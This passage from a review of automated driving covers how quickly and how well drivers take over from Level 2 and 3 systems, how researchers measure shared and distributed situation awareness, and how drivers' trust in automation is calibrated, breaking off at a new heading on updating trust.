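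Zhang and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the logarithm of takeover time, so the factors multiply. The model predicts that a driver looking at a mounted screen will take over 2.15 seconds after an urgent, audible request. A handheld device multiplies that time by 1.26 and surrounding traffic by 1.20, so the prediction for a driver dealing with both is about 3.3 seconds. Age had no consistent effect, even though some studies compared people in their twenties with people around 70.

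These averages probably flatter the drivers. Someone who never responds has no takeover time, so the worst cases drop out of the mean.

### Why a fast takeover can be a bad one

A fast takeover can still be unsafe, for example if the driver brakes hard one second after the request with a lorry close behind. Researchers therefore measure what the car does afterwards and what the driver checked, as well as the takeover time.

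| Measure | Definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | Smallest value of the gap divided by the closing speed | Usually ignores vehicles behind or alongside |
| Maximum acceleration | Largest value of √(*a*² + *b*²), where *a* is forward or backward acceleration and *b* is sideways | Hard braking is sometimes the right response |
| Lane deviation | How far the car strays from its intended position in the lane | Hard to interpret during a deliberate lane change |
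| Missed checks | Whether the driver skipped the mirrors or the look over the shoulder | A driver can look without taking anything in |

How takeover speed relates to takeover quality depends on what one compares. In *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) had 57 drivers each take over nine times at 100 km/h, with 7 seconds to avoid a collision scene. Nobody crashed, but denser traffic led to harder braking, sharper steering and shorter times to collision. Drivers with 5 or 6 seconds left after taking over drove best.

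Drivers always had 7 seconds to take over, so those with 5 or 6 seconds left had taken over within 1 or 2. These quick drivers did better than others facing the same deadline. Across different situations, however, quick takeovers tend to occur where the danger is most urgent, and they come with rougher driving. A takeover time therefore means little without the time budget.

So the experiment also did not test whether slow drivers would do as well if the car gave them more time. Liang and colleagues propose a rule for doing this, which predicts a driver's takeover time and adds 6.35 seconds if the prediction is 3 seconds or less, and 5.30 seconds otherwise. The resulting times fit drivers' stated preferences better than a fixed 7 seconds (the average error was 13% smaller), but nobody has driven with the rule. Oddly, it would also give some slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver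 with a predicted time of 3.0 seconds would get 9.35 seconds, while one at 3.1 would get only 8.4.

*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, by Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), analyses 466 takeovers from the same kind of experiment. The researchers tried to predict each driver's performance from traits such as age and experience, then added measures of situation awareness or of spare capacity, meaning how far the driver's ability exceeds the task's demands. Adding situation awareness improved predictions of how soon drivers looked at the road and pressed the button to take control. Adding spare capacity improved predictions of how hard they braked, accelerated and steered, reducing the error by 10 to 14%. Neither measure improved predictions of minimum time to collision by much.

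If that holds up, a display that improves awareness could make drivers respond sooner without making them drive more smoothly. But drivers rated their own capacity after each takeover, and a rough takeover may have lowered the rating. Their satisfaction is also a poor guide to takeover quality, since drivers who looked at the mirrors only briefly tended to be happier with their performance.

### How long drivers need to rebuild awareness

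Earlier research summarised by Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) found that visually distracted drivers need about 7 seconds to regain situation awareness. The average takeover in the 2019 meta-analysis took 2.72 seconds. These figures suggest that a typical driver could be in control for about 4 seconds, or 120 metres at 100 km/h, before fully understanding the traffic, although the comparison is rough because the figures come from different tasks.

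In one experiment, fifty people played a tablet game during an automated simulator trip of about 45 minutes. Those who had 4 seconds' notice before resuming manual driving looked at 29% of the latent hazards, which are places where a danger might emerge but has not yet done so. Those who had 6 seconds looked at 47%. The two extra seconds helped, but drivers still missed more than half of the hazards. The experiment had no group that drove manually throughout, so it is hard to know how many an ordinary driver would have spotted.

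The short time budgets in these studies suit sudden obstacles, but many takeovers are foreseeable. Tan and Zhang point out in *The Relationship Between Takeover Request Lead Time and Drivers' Situation Awareness* that a car can schedule the request for a motorway exit in advance. The exit has been on the route since the start of the journey, so there is little reason to limit the driver to 7 seconds' notice.

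### Sound, light, vibration and scent

A purely visual takeover request is a poor choice because a driver looking at a phone can miss it. In Zhang and colleagues' meta-analysis, adding sound and adding vibration each cut the average takeover time by 1.41 seconds compared with a visual request alone, although five or fewer studies tested each. A sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and a vibration can get through to someone watching a film with the volume up.

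*Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026) pooled 19 studies of takeover requests that drivers feel. These haptic requests generally produced faster responses than visual ones, particularly when the driver was busy with a visual task, and combining them with other kinds of signal could work better than haptic signals alone. Vibration at the hands often produced faster responses than vibration in the seat, but this depended on the context. A driver holding a tablet cannot feel the steering wheel vibrate, whereas the seat is almost always in contact with the driver. The analysis covers response times and does not show whether drivers who felt the request also drove better.

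Scent has an extra timing problem because it takes time to reach the driver. In Wang, Luo and colleagues' *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026), an experimenter sprayed peppermint either at the audible request or 3 seconds before it. Drivers reported smelling it in 8 of 13 trials with the later spray but only 2 of 8 with the earlier one. The researchers did not measure when the scent reached the driver, and technical faults left them with 33 usable trials, so the study is weak evidence on whether peppermint helps, but it does show why a slow signal should only supplement a sound.

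A constant display of the car's status does not replace a good takeover request either. In *In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning*, Hager, Sabry and colleagues (2026) had 50 people follow a lead vehicle at 80 km/h, only 10 metres behind it. The connection between the vehicles then broke as the leader braked. In half the trials, a screen showed the gap and whether the vehicles were connected, with an alarm if the gap became too small. Without the screen, drivers intervened about 80% more often while everything was still working. But the screen did not make them respond faster when the connection broke. Collisions were more common with the screen in all three braking scenarios (33 to 45% of trials, against 18 to 27% without it), though this difference could be due to chance (*p* = 0.11). If the difference is real, drivers may have waited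 too long because the screen reassured them.

### Handing over in stages, or stopping

The car can hand back control in several steps, for example by first warning the driver to get ready and later to take control. In an experiment that Liang and colleagues cite in their work on time budgets, drivers preferred an interval of 7 seconds between the two warnings. With 9 seconds, they paid more attention to what they had been doing before.

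The car can also hand over only part of the task. In *Partially Automated Driving as a Fallback Level of High Automation*, Gold, Damböck and colleagues had drivers monitor the automation at a system limit, either with their hands on the wheel or only by watching, instead of taking over completely. This keeps the automation's steering available and suits cases where the software has low confidence but may well be correct. However, it also makes the driver a supervisor at short notice, which is a difficult role.

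If the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car needs to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre, stopping in the safest place it can reach. That may be the hard shoulder or, failing that, its own lane with the hazard lights on. The longer the car waits for the driver, the less road it has left for braking. From 100 km/h, braking gently at 2 m/s² takes 193 metres, nearly all the distance the car would cover at that speed in a 7-second takeover window. If it waits 4 seconds for the driver, it has 83 metres left and must brake at 4.6 m/s². Slowing down as soon as it issues the request would reduce the braking needed later and give the driver more time, though it may surprise the traffic behind.

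*Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation* (Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch, 2022) suggests a way to decide between asking the driver to take over and stopping the car. The car continuously estimates how far ahead the automation can still drive safely and from what point the driver could take over. Suppose the automation can drive safely for another 200 metres. If the driver could be ready within 150 metres, there is a 50-metre overlap in which either could drive, so the car issues a two-stage warning. If a drowsy driver needs 250 metres, there is a 50-metre gap in which neither can drive safely. The car then starts the minimal-risk manoeuvre without asking and informs the driver that it will not allow a takeover.

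That last step is questionable for the same reason as blocking emergency steering, since the driver may have just seen a clear way past the obstacle. Herzberger and colleagues present the concept as a first sketch and plan a simulator comparison.

### Tired drivers, practised drivers and real roads

Only five of the 129 studies in the 2019 meta-analysis used a real car. Simulators probably distort takeover times in both directions. People may not hurry because they know they cannot get hurt, but they also know that a request is coming. In 92 of the studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people take over about one second faster the second time. In Liang, Calvert and van Lint's experiment, which followed a ten-minute practice drive, each request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation took over, whereas a commuter might go months without one. The effects are likely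 to run in the same direction on real roads (a handheld device will slow people down there too), but the exact number of seconds is much less certain.

Fatigue is harder to reproduce in a short session. Long stretches of uneventful automated driving make people sleepy, and Liang and colleagues cite a study in which drivers had 5 seconds to take over. Tired drivers braked harder, chose worse paths and had a higher risk of crashing than alert ones. In the few comparisons that Zhang and colleagues found, drivers whose eyes had been closed took 1.19 seconds longer to take over than alert drivers with no other task.

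The largest set of real takeovers comes from Level 2 cars, where drivers often take over without a request. Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 clips from 364 drivers for *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) and studied 6,206 in which the driver stayed in lane or kept following another vehicle. In 66% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the automation switched off.

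In 2,031 cases the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. Drivers may have taken over because the danger was already growing, so this doesn't show that they made things worse. Braking also takes time to work. With a closing speed of *c* and a gap of *s*, the time to collision starts to rise only when the car's deceleration relative to the vehicle ahead exceeds *c*²/*s*. At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 40 metres, that is 2.5 m/s². If the gap shrinks to 20 metres before the driver brakes properly, it is 5 m/s².

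In takeovers with braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the automation switched off. An experiment that stops measuring at the driver's first input would miss this period. However, the recordings come from cars running or connected to openpilot, an open-source driving system whose users are probably keener on the technology than most drivers. They also contain no video of the driver, so they cannot show how someone absorbed in a film would have coped.

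Studies of ordinary size provide little evidence about the rarest failures. Zhang and colleagues warn that accidents may come from takeover times beyond the 99.999th percentile, for instance when the driver is asleep. If a fleet issued a million takeover requests, about ten would lead to takeover times that long, but there would probably be none among the 4,556 participants in the meta-analysis if each took over once.

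## Shared situation awareness and how it is measured

A driver can take over within three seconds without knowing there is a motorcycle close behind. Reaction times don't measure what drivers know, so researchers test that too. Most of their tests derive from the work of Mica Endsley, whose 1988 definition of situation awareness has three levels: perception, comprehension and projection. Researchers still disagree about how to extend her definition from one person to a driver and a vehicle.

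### Three levels at a bus stop

Suppose a Level 2 car is travelling at 50 km/h along a city street. A bus is standing at a stop 40 metres ahead on the right, and the car will reach it in about three seconds. A woman who has just got off the bus is walking along the pavement towards the front of it.

| Level | What an aware driver has grasped |
|---|---|
| 1. Perception | There is a bus at the stop and a woman on the pavement |
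| 2. Comprehension | She may want to cross, and the bus will hide her and the car from each other |
| 3. Projection | She could step out in front of the bus just as the car gets there |

A driver can go wrong at any of these levels. One driver is looking at the centre screen and never sees the woman. Another sees her but assumes she is walking home along the pavement. A third expects her to cross but wrongly assumes that the car will slow down. A driver supervising automation therefore has to keep track of the car as well as the street. In a silent failure, the driver most needs to know that the car has not detected the hazard.

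The levels don't have to occur in order. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Agent Teaming Situation Awareness (ATSA)* that the higher levels also direct the lower ones. A driver who expects people to cross near buses will watch the gap in front of a bus before anyone appears there. In 1995, Kip Smith and Peter Hancock built a rival model around a loop in which expectations guide where a person looks and what the person finds changes those expectations.

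Stanton, Salmon and colleagues cite evidence in *State-of-Science* that the better someone understands a situation, the more economically they represent it. An experienced driver may retain little more than "bus, someone could step out" and be unable to say what colour the bus was. That driver is well prepared for someone stepping out but would do badly in a test that asked about too many details.

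### Shared awareness and distributed awareness

In 2001, Endsley and Jones applied the three levels to teams. In Gao and colleagues' summary of their account, a team has good awareness when each member knows what they need to know for their own role. Shared awareness covers only the information that members need in common. At the bus stop, the driver and the car both need to detect the woman because either may have to brake for her, but only the car needs the exact distance to the kerb.

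Neville Stanton and Paul Salmon locate awareness in the system as a whole. *Distributed situation awareness in dynamic systems* (Stanton, Stewart and colleagues, 2006) sets out this view with the example of a fire crew. A handheld gas analyser measures the fumes and compares them with a threshold. The firefighter carrying it reads the meter and decides to leave the building. The incident commander never sees the reading, but sees the firefighter pause in the doorway, concludes that gas is endangering the crew and switches to a defensive response. Each agent has a different view of the scene, but the crew gets out because the views are compatible and enough information passes between the agents.

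Stanton and colleagues argue that designers should not always aim for shared awareness, because the agents have different purposes. A car that displayed everything its sensors detected would support their case, since the woman would be one mark among hundreds on the display. Salmon and Plant, in *Distributed situation awareness*, have since used automated vehicles as a case for extending the approach to whole societies.

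The fire crew example also shows the risk of relying on distributed awareness. The commander has to interpret a pause, and Stanton's group admit that signals which depend on custom may cause problems for people who are new to a system. An experienced owner may realise from a slight drop in speed that the car's software has registered the bus, but someone who rented the car that morning would probably miss the signal.

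When information does not get through, the result can be fatal, as in the loss of Air France Flight 447, which Stanton and colleagues discuss in their later review. Ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed, so the automation had no valid reading and the autopilot disconnected. The crew did not know why the autopilot had disconnected, what control inputs would stabilise the aircraft, or that it had stalled. An analysis of the pilots' awareness alone would leave out the frozen sensors.

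Kaufman, Kirsh and Weibel (2024), in *Developing Situational Awareness for Joint Action with Autonomous Vehicles*, conclude that people and automated vehicles usually need both kinds of awareness. They imagine a nervous mother riding in a driverless taxi in heavy rain. She can let the taxi calculate the distance to the nearest car. But the taxi also shows her the vehicles it has detected, and if one were missing from the display, she would know that the taxi had a gap in its awareness.

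This seems the most useful position for supervised driving. At the bus stop, the driver and the car can have different information as long as whichever has to act gets the necessary facts in time. If the software has missed the woman, the driver needs to know that the car will not brake for her. Stanton's group use the term "meta-SA" for knowledge about what other agents know. It is the part of awareness that a supervising driver most needs to share, and the hardest to get from looking at the road.

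Shared situation awareness also has to keep up with changes in the car's plans. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming* that people can share awareness with an AI system that revises its own plans as it goes and still lose effective oversight of it. For example, a driver who checked the planned path two seconds ago may be relying on a path that the car has since dropped.

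### Whether a machine can be aware

Stanton's group count the gas analyser among the agents that have situation awareness, at least in the sense that it holds relevant information. By the same standard, a road sign would be aware of the speed limit. In a later review, the group call their idea particularly controversial, citing a 2015 paper by Endsley. Their 2006 paper also offers a more modest interpretation, in which the analyser perceives, the firefighter comprehends and the commander projects, so only the three together have all the levels of situation awareness.

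Unlike a gas analyser, driving software detects objects, classifies them and predicts where they will go, which corresponds roughly to Endsley's three levels. Gao and colleagues argue that AI systems need to form their own situation awareness to coordinate with people. Whether the software is aware as a person is depends on what "aware" implies about experience, but engineers can do their work without settling that question.

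They can instead ask whether the software represents a given fact correctly and uses it. Gonzalez and co-authors built a computer model of human cognition and considered scoring it with the freeze-and-ask test that researchers give to people. An engineer could similarly stop a recorded drive and check whether the software's list of detected objects includes a pedestrian near the bus.

Drivers and software differ in how they handle what they cannot see, which is important for safety. A driver who cannot see past a bus knows that someone could be behind it. Software that has failed to detect a person there has no record of that person, and it has no record that the area is hidden unless its engineers have programmed it to represent blind spots.

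The choice of theory also affects how investigators assign blame. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, a review of 14 earlier reviews, warns that investigators who treat awareness purely as an individual's ability may accuse people of having "lost" it. Investigators who analyze the whole system would also ask why the information never reached those people.

### Counting eight facts

The disagreement becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose that eight facts are relevant at the bus stop, and that driver and vehicle each hold six of them. (The example is invented.)

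| Fact | Driver | Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| A bus is standing at the stop | Yes | Yes |
| The oncoming lane is clear | Yes | Yes |
| The traffic light beyond the bus is green | Yes | Yes |
| The car is doing 50 km/h | Yes | Yes |
| A woman has got off the bus | Yes | No |
| She is heading for the front of it | Yes | No |
| A motorcycle is close behind | No | Yes |
| The car will pass the bus without slowing | No | Yes |

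Each scores 6 out of 8, or 75%. They share four facts, so the overlap is 50%. Together they hold all eight, so the combined score is 100%.

The combined score is perfect because the driver and the software together have all the facts, but the car could still hit the woman. The software has not registered her, so it will not brake, and the driver does not know that the car is not slowing down.

But more overlap is not always better. If the driver and the vehicle each score 75%, their overlap can be anywhere from 50% to 75%. At 75%, they have the same six facts and miss the same two. If those two are the facts about the woman, neither has noticed her. A designer who maximised overlap could give the driver and the vehicle the same blind spots, which is a good argument for Stanton's side.

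The percentages also give every fact equal weight. If the car displayed its planned path, the driver's score would rise to 88% and the overlap to 63%. Displaying the motorcycle instead would raise both figures by the same amounts, but the driver would still expect the car to slow down for the woman.

Endsley and Jones's definition partly solves this problem by counting only the facts that both parties need. If those facts are the bus, the oncoming lane, the woman, her direction and the planned path, driver and vehicle share two of the five, or 40%. But someone still has to choose which facts to count, and that choice can change the result more than anything the driver does. Even so, *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that shared awareness, calculated from freeze-test scores, predicts how well teams perform.

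### Stopping the scene to ask questions

To fill in the driver's column of such a table, researchers mostly use one of four kinds of measure.

| Measure | Procedure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze test, usually SAGAT | Stop the simulation at unpredictable moments, hide the scene and ask questions | Share of correct answers, by level |
| Real-time probe, usually SPAM | Ask one question at a time while the task continues | Accuracy and time to answer |
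| Self-rating, usually SART | Have people rate their own awareness afterwards | Points on a scale |
| Gaze and physiology | Record the eyes, brain or heart throughout | Signals that tend to go with awareness |

Endsley's method for measuring situation awareness is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Researchers first analyse the task to find out what a person needs to know at each level, then write questions with verifiable answers. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, the questions should be clear, cover only what is relevant and leave no room for opinion.

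Smith, Endsley (Tristan, not Mica) and Clark (2025) ran a typical freeze test in *Predicting Situation Awareness from Physiological Signals*. Their 31 participants spent 24 minutes on a set of simulated piloting tasks. The simulation froze twelve times, at varying intervals of 1.5 to 2.5 minutes so that participants could not prepare. Each time, the displays went blank and participants answered 18 yes-or-no questions, six for each level, drawn at random from a bank of 91. A perception question might be whether a certain fuel pump was on, a comprehension question whether the level in a tank was rising or falling, and a projection question whether the tank would drop below its limit in the next 30 seconds.

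At the bus stop, the corresponding questions could be whether there is a pedestrian on the right, whether she can see the car, and whether the car will slow down before it reaches the bus.

Yes-or-no questions are easy to score, but people can guess. Someone who knows the answers to 9 of the 18 questions and guesses the rest will get about 13 or 14 right, so a score of 75% can mean that the person knew only half the answers.

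SAGAT has the best record of the four kinds of measure. *Measuring Situation Awareness* reports that it detected the difference researchers expected in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as designed. The other studies had, for example, frozen the scene only once or twice, saved the questions for the end or merged all the answers into one score. This evidence comes from Endsley's own reviews, though they cover studies by many other researchers. Critics warn that some ways of selecting significant results can make SAGAT seem to predict performance better than it does.

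A freeze may also change the awareness it is meant to measure. If the first set of questions includes one about pedestrians, the driver may look out for pedestrians until the next freeze. None of the 11 studies that tested for harm to performance or workload found any, but they did not establish whether the questions change what people notice. The result also depends heavily on how good the questions are, and researchers have to write new ones for each task. The method cannot be used on real roads because traffic cannot be paused.

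SAGAT's success is also partly due to its theory. Salmon, in *Measuring Situation Awareness in Complex Systems*, points out that researchers usually develop a measure to fit a particular model of awareness, and SAGAT fits Endsley's three levels. Because researchers often use SAGAT to check other measures, a method can look invalid just because it captures something different, such as how well a team communicates.

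### Asking without stopping

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter offers questions while the scene keeps running. The person can put off a question until a convenient moment, and the score combines the accuracy of the answer with how long it took. The displays stay visible, so people can look up an answer they don't remember. Some researchers would count this as a strength, because a driver who knows where to look may be well aware of the situation without having memorised anything.

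SPAM detected the expected difference in only 64% of studies. Its scores also tend to vary with workload, and people can postpone questions until they are less busy, so it misses the moments when their awareness is probably worst. In 6 of 15 studies, the questions harmed performance or added to workload.

These problems are worse in a car on the road. If the experimenter asks whether anything is close behind, the driver will look in the mirror, see the motorcycle and answer correctly because of the question. The driver will also have looked away from the bus for a second. Real-time probes probably suit long, steady stretches of supervision better than the few seconds around a hazard.

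### Asking drivers to rate themselves

Self-ratings are easy to collect and don't interrupt the task. The best-known scale is the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which people fill in after the task. They rate how complex and changeable the situation was, how much attention they had to spare, and how well they understood the situation.

Most studies have found no significant correlation between SART and the tests with right and wrong answers. Self-ratings seem to reflect how confident and busy people felt. They also depend on how things turned out, since people who did well tend to conclude that they must have been aware. In one study that tested accuracy and recorded confidence, people with higher SART ratings were more confident but less accurate.

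It is hard to tell whether a scale measures awareness or workload, because workload affects awareness. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), people inspected a site with unmanned vehicles, and their awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose. A scale that measured only workload would therefore seem to track awareness quite well in such an experiment, but it would underrate the awareness of a busy driver who was keeping up.

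Confidence is still worth measuring, as long as researchers don't mistake it for knowledge. If two drivers each answer six of eight questions correctly, the one who is unsure about the other two will probably check the mirror, while the one who feels certain about all eight has no reason to. Researchers can distinguish these drivers by using a self-rating alongside a freeze test, but not by using either measure alone.

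Hospitals often have trained observers rate awareness instead of asking people to judge themselves. But observers tend to rate awareness less reliably than other skills such as communication, because they cannot see it directly.

### Eyes, brain and heart

Gaze and physiological signals can be recorded continuously without asking the driver questions, so they are attractive for the driver monitoring already found in cars. An eye tracker can show how often and for how long the driver looked at the woman, and how widely the driver's gaze moved around the scene. In studies, drivers who spread their visual attention more widely tended to have better situation awareness.

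Gaze is mostly evidence of what the driver perceives, not of whether the driver expects the woman to cross. Of ten studies that compared eye tracking with SAGAT or a variant of it, only four found a significant correlation between the two on any eye measure. Eye measures also change with workload, emotion, lighting and age, and the equipment can be uncomfortable for people who wear glasses.

Brain recordings might reveal more about comprehension and projection. Three studies compared electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp, with question-based tests. All three found a positive correlation, but this is a small number of studies. Heart rate has given mixed results and also rises with workload.

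Smith and colleagues tried to predict freeze-test scores from six sensors at once, which tracked the eyes, heart, breathing, sweat and two kinds of brain signal. They measured success by Q², which is 1 for perfect prediction of new data and 0 if the model does no better than always predicting the average.

| Score to predict | Q² |
|---|---|
| Perception | 0.14 |
| Comprehension | 0.00 |
| Projection | 0.26 |
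| Total | 0.36 |

These models did better than ones trained on shuffled scores, so the signals contain information about awareness. But even with two brain sensors, an eye tracker and electrodes on the chest and foot, the models left most of the variation in scores unexplained and could not predict comprehension. A production car, with far fewer sensors, is unlikely to do better.

### Mapping what the system knows

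These methods all test people, so none of them measures distributed awareness. Stanton's group developed a different method and tried it in simulators of a warship's operations room. They observed the officers at work and listened to the radio exchanges, then interviewed an expert about the decisions in each scenario. They extracted "knowledge objects" from the interviews, linked them in a network of short statements and marked which were active in each phase of the task.

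For the bus stop, the network might include "woman leaves bus" and "bus hides woman". An engineer could then check whether each piece of information can reach the part of the system that needs it, and what would happen if a link were missing.

The network shows well what has to be known and how that knowledge might travel, but not whether a particular driver had it at a given moment. It also relies on an expert's memory. *Measuring Situation Awareness* found few tools for measuring the awareness of whole systems, and most existing work models such awareness instead of measuring it. One difficulty is that researchers cannot question a machine as they would a person.

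### Better awareness does not guarantee better driving

Designers usually try to improve awareness because they expect it to improve performance. Bakdash et al. (2021) tested this by pooling 678 correlations between awareness and performance from 77 papers. The average correlation was 0.26, so differences in awareness account for about 7% of the differences in performance. Individual correlations could plausibly fall anywhere between −0.15 and 0.60. They concluded that a design which improves awareness may not improve performance much, and that the major theories may need revising.

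A later meta-analysis in the journal *Ergonomics*, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), combined 87 studies and described the association as moderate. Its results may be close to those of Bakdash's team, who also found average effects of about medium size or smaller, so the disagreement is partly about how large an effect to expect.

Several things can weaken the link between a driver's awareness and performance. An aware driver can still brake too late or too gently, and an unaware driver can avoid a collision because the woman waits for the car to pass. The automation may also deal with the hazard whatever the driver knows. Supervised driving should weaken the link further, because for most of the journey the driver's awareness doesn't affect what the car does, and it starts to matter when the car makes a mistake.

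### Forty-eight drivers and a missing box

*From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a display could help drivers notice silent failures. The 48 participants, aged 23 to 42, sat in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car. Three groups of 12 had graphics overlaid on their view of the road, and the fourth group had none.

| Overlay | In normal driving | In a silent failure |
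|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | Coloured boxes around pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals | No box around the hazard |
| Planned path | A green line for the next 3 to 5 seconds of driving | The line runs into the hazard |
| Both | Boxes and line | A missing box, a line into the hazard, or both |

Each driver met six silent failures, in which no alarm sounded. In three of them the hazard was in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light. In the other three, an object such as a parked car or an advertising board hid the hazard at first. Half of each group drove by day and half by night. The simulation paused once the driver had braked or steered firmly enough to count as taking over. The driver then rated their awareness on a ten-item questionnaire, and also rated their trust and how safe they had felt.

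| Compared with no overlay | Self-rated awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Detected objects | +0.61 | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | +15.5 |
| Both | No significant difference | +20.8 |

Awareness ratings averaged 5.2 and ranged from 2.3 to 7, so a gain of 0.61 points is noticeable. Drivers who saw both the boxes and the planned path rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only the boxes, a difference of about three quarters of that gain. Wang and colleagues suspect that the combined display was too cluttered.

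Drivers took over before the collision in 186 of the 218 events analysed, and the overlays had no significant main effect on whether they did (*p* = 0.2). The surroundings made much more difference. Drivers took over about 1.1 seconds earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when something hid it at first, and about 0.6 seconds later at night than by day.

The overlays may still have been useful. With 12 drivers per group, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. The test also adjusted for self-rated awareness, so it could have missed a benefit that worked through awareness.

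Wang and colleagues looked for such a benefit with a path analysis, which separates the part of an effect that passes through another variable from the part that doesn't. All three overlays were associated with higher awareness, and higher awareness was associated with more successful takeovers. The overlays had almost no direct effect on takeover success. The researchers take this as evidence that displays help mainly by improving awareness.

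The result could have another explanation, because drivers rated their awareness after the event, when they already knew whether they had taken over in time. A driver who has just hit a pedestrian is unlikely to report excellent awareness. If boxes make people feel well informed, and success makes people think they must have been aware, the path analysis would show the same pattern even if the boxes had helped nobody. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

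They take some reassurance from EEG recordings, in which higher ratings went with weaker alpha waves towards the back of the head, a known sign of visual attention. But the statistical model behind this finding, which also included trust, explained only about 5% of the variation. Their discussion also contradicts the results by describing higher awareness at night, when ratings were 0.25 points lower.

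The definition of success was also generous. Drivers succeeded if they had started to brake or steer before the collision, and the simulation then skipped the rest of the event. The average lead time was 1.1 seconds, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres. An emergency stop from that speed at 8 m/s² takes 12 metres. With so small an average margin, some of the successful drivers would probably still have hit something.

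### What the overlays ask of the driver

A missing box is easy to overlook, because the driver must see the woman before noticing that she has no box. Its absence then shows that the car has not registered her. That is useful to a driver who was relying on the car to brake, but it does little for one who was not looking. It also cannot help with someone still hidden behind the bus, because the driver cannot yet see that person.

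A path that runs into a pedestrian ought to be easier to notice, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which showing the planned path improved responses to silent failures. In their own study, the clearest effect of the path display was that drivers trusted the system more than those with no overlay, even though they gave each rating just after a silent failure. One possible reason is that the line had matched the car's movements during the normal driving between failures, so the system seemed predictable. Whether or not the extra trust was deserved, a display meant to expose failures should not make drivers more comfortable with a car that is failing.

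The car cannot highlight a woman it has failed to detect, but designers could remove unimportant boxes, such as those around parked cars on the far side of the road, so that a missing box near the planned path is easier to notice. This reduced display would be worth testing against the full set of boxes, since the combined display in this experiment suggests that extra graphics have a drawback.

A better test would also measure awareness before the driver knows the outcome. The researchers could freeze the simulator while the woman is still on the pavement, hide the scene, and ask the driver whether the car has detected her and whether it will slow down. The freeze would interrupt the takeover, so other events would have to run to the end without questions. With only six events per driver, that would require a much larger sample.

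## Calibrated trust and what changes it

In the overlay experiment, drivers who saw the car's planned path trusted it more, even just after it had failed. This was an improvement only if the car deserved the extra trust. Researchers therefore distinguish trustworthiness, which is how well the automation performs in the current conditions, from trust, which is the driver's attitude towards it. Reliance is what the driver does, such as leaving the system on or looking away from the road.

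### From attitude to behaviour

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) set out the account that much later research on cars builds on. A driver's beliefs about a system shape their trust in it, trust shapes their intention to use it, and they act on that intention if circumstances allow. For example, a driver can trust a lane-keeping system and still steer by hand because the exit is 300 metres away and switching the system on isn't worth the effort.

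Self-confidence also affects reliance. In one experiment that Lee and See review, a navigation aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city than in an unfamiliar one. A driver who switches the automation off may therefore have lost trust in it, or may feel able to do better without it.

Parasuraman and Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), named two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly. Disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped. Lee and See give the cruise ship Royal Majesty as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers.

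### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Overtrust tends to lead to misuse and distrust to disuse, so Lee and See ask how well a person's trust matches what the automation can do. They call the overall match calibration. Resolution is how precisely the person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability.

Suppose a lane-keeping system encounters three kinds of road equally often, and three drivers each estimate how many bends it will take without help. (The figures are invented.)

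| Conditions | What the car manages | Ana's estimate | Ben's estimate | Carla's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry motorway | 99% | 83% | 99% | 89% |
| Heavy rain | 90% | 83% | 97% | 80% |
| Roadworks | 60% | 83% | 95% | 50% |

Ana's trust exactly matches the car's performance on average, but it has no resolution, and she expects far too much at the roadworks. Ben overtrusts the car in rain and even more at roadworks. Carla underestimates the car by about ten points everywhere, so she will sometimes steer when she doesn't need to, but she is the most likely of the three to have her hands ready at the roadworks. Ana would score best in a study that compared only average trust with average performance.

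Lee and See's third property, specificity, has two forms. With high functional specificity, a driver can trust the speed control while distrusting the steering. With high temporal specificity, trust changes from moment to moment as the car's capability does. People can trust functions separately, as operators of simulated industrial plants did when a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce their trust in similar controllers that worked independently. A car that displays one icon for both steering and speed gives its driver less chance to tell the two apart.

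### Where a driver's trust comes from

In their review *Trust in automation*, Hoff and Bashir (2015) used 127 experiments from 101 papers to sort the influences on trust into three layers.

- **Dispositional trust** is a person's general tendency to trust automation.
- **Situational trust** depends on the circumstances and the person's state, such as heavy traffic or tiredness.
- **Learned trust** comes from knowledge of the system. Some of it exists before the first drive, from advertising or friends, and the rest develops during use.

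Trusting people are not necessarily gullible. Lee and See describe an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7%. They hypothesize that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system.

A manufacturer can do little about a driver's disposition to trust, but it can influence learned trust a lot, because it writes the advertising and the manual and decides what the car shows the driver on the road.

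### A rule for updating trust

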